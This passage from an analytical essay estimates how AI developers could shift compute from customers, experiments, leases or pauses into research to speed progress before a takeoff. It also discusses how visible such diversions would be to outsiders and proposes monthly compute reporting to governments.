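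Better algorithms may matter more than any diversion. In Davidson's median estimate, effective compute grows by 1.3 orders of magnitude a year while AI crosses the gap. Algorithms contribute 0.8, higher spending 0.3 and cheaper computing 0.2. At that rate, 13 months of algorithmic progress would increase effective compute as much as the 40% pool would. Developers would still need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

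### Ordinary growth uses up the outside supply

The chips available for diversion are not a permanent reserve. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers that quadruple their compute every year go from 20% of the world's total to about 80% within five years. As their share rises, the most they could gain by taking everyone else's chips falls:

| Share of the world's compute that two developers use | Largest gain from all other chips | Months of growth at 3x a year |
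|---|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 5x | 18 |
| 40% (after about 2.5 years) | 2.5x | 10 |
| 80% (within 5 years) | 1.25x | 2 |

If four or five leading developers grow this fast, the remaining chips will run out sooner. Epoch AI warns that to keep quadrupling compute after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Otherwise the developers' compute would grow more slowly, although better chips and steady spending would still add to it.

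OpenAI's recent growth already makes a national pool less valuable to it. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers together had 3.5 times as much R&D compute as OpenAI alone. If OpenAI reaches 7 million H100e at the end of 2026 and uses half for R&D, an American pool of 8 million H100e, the high estimate, would be only 2.3 times OpenAI's R&D compute. The pool would then be worth seven months of build-out, down from 11.

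### User services and pauses build up new reserves

When a leading developer rents chips that a smaller company used before, it may use them to serve its own customers. The chips are then easier to divert, because the developer no longer has to persuade anyone to hand them over. If s is the share of a developer's compute that serves users, taking all of those chips multiplies its other compute by

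gain = 1 / (1 − s)

Users take 50% of OpenAI's compute, so diverting their share to R&D would double its R&D compute. If their share rose to two thirds, diverting it would triple R&D compute. Even if two developers used 80% of the world's compute, they could therefore still double their R&D compute by cutting off their users, as long as users had half of the developers' compute.

Growing demand for tokens could raise the share of computing power that goes to paying customers, but it doesn't always do so. Anthropic's paying customers got a smaller share in early 2026 than a year earlier.

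Taking chips from customers is also becoming more expensive, because those customers are spending more. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that a group of Anthropic customers who spent $100 a year earlier would now spend about $900. More efficient models could free some chips without losing that revenue. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Opus 5.5 model cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware. Part of that saving came from a lower price, so the computing used per task fell by less than 40%. If OpenAI could serve the same users with a quarter fewer chips, it could raise its R&D compute by 25%, about as much as two months of build-out would add.

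Pauses in training can also create a reserve. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. A developer can't store unused computing time, but new chips keep arriving while it waits. If its number of chips grows fourfold a year, it has 1.4 times as many after three months, twice as many after six and four times as many after a year. It can then start a much larger run than the one it postponed, without waiting for hardware.

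If chip deliveries continue during a pause in AI development, governments and safety researchers gain time while the pause lasts, but compute can quickly return to its old schedule afterwards. Fewer chips would accumulate if the pause also reduced new orders. Such a pause would be harder to arrange, because developers sign contracts years ahead and also need chips to serve their users.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* examines a pause that stops work on better algorithms while spending on compute continues. It assumes that a takeoff starts once investment, chip efficiency and algorithms together reach a fixed level. If more of that level comes from chips, many algorithmic improvements are still undiscovered when the takeoff begins, and developers have more hardware to run AI researchers that can find them.

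In the model, tripling the rate at which investment approaches its limit before the takeoff raises the takeoff's maximum speed from 24 to 52 factors of ten a year. The effect almost disappears if the extra hardware doesn't let developers run more AI researchers. Several of the model's numbers are arbitrary, so these speeds are not predictions.

One reader argued that the model underestimates the benefit of spending early because it treats the room for more investment as fixed, even though growing chip production doubles that room every couple of years. Another pointed out that these technical limits determine the speed of a takeoff only if nobody controls it. A pause might give governments time to set up controls, and developers could then advance far more slowly than their chips allow.

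### What outsiders would notice

Slack is useful only if somebody notices that a developer is speeding up, and diversions vary a good deal in how visible they are:

| Diversion | What outsiders could see | Other likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments to one training run | Almost nothing before the model is released | None needed |
| Idle hours to research | Almost nothing | None needed |
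| All new chips to research | Usage limits stay tight and revenue growth slows | Demand grew faster than expected |
| Free users' chips to research | Tighter limits or weaker free models | Cost cutting or a product launch |
| A large lease | Higher rental prices, company filings, a new user at a known site | More paying customers |
| A government pool | Cloud customers lose access, companies sue | Few |

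Users notice lower usage limits almost immediately, as they did when OpenAI launched GPT-5. But they can't tell from the limits where the chips went, because a developer also lowers limits when it has too many customers.

Rental prices are even harder to interpret, because a rise like the one in early 2026 could come from demand for more chips either to train models or to serve customers.

Leases of whole sites are easier to trace. Epoch AI's public list of record-holding data centers names SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. But both companies had announced that deal, and satellite images alone would not have revealed it.

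Company accounts are more informative but are published late. The estimate that Anthropic's paying customers used at most 27% of its compute in the first half of 2026 comes from accounts published on October 26, nearly four months after the period ended. A developer that diverted its serving chips in January could have used them for almost ten months before such figures came out, and the whole diversion is equivalent to only six months of growth at OpenAI's rate.

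A developer that wanted to avoid attention could keep serving its existing users with the same chips and give all its new chips to research. If OpenAI did this from the end of 2025 while its total computing power grew fourfold a year, it would have about 6.1 million H100e for R&D after a year instead of 3.5 million, putting it nearly five months ahead of schedule. Customers would see only that the service had stopped expanding, which also happens when a company can't get enough chips.

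Governments could learn more by asking developers to report each month how they divide their compute. A sharp rise in the R&D share would show that chips had been moved from serving users, and a single job that occupied most of the R&D chips would show that chips had been moved from experiments. Developers would have to report honestly or let someone check, since the same chips in the same building can do all of these kinds of work.
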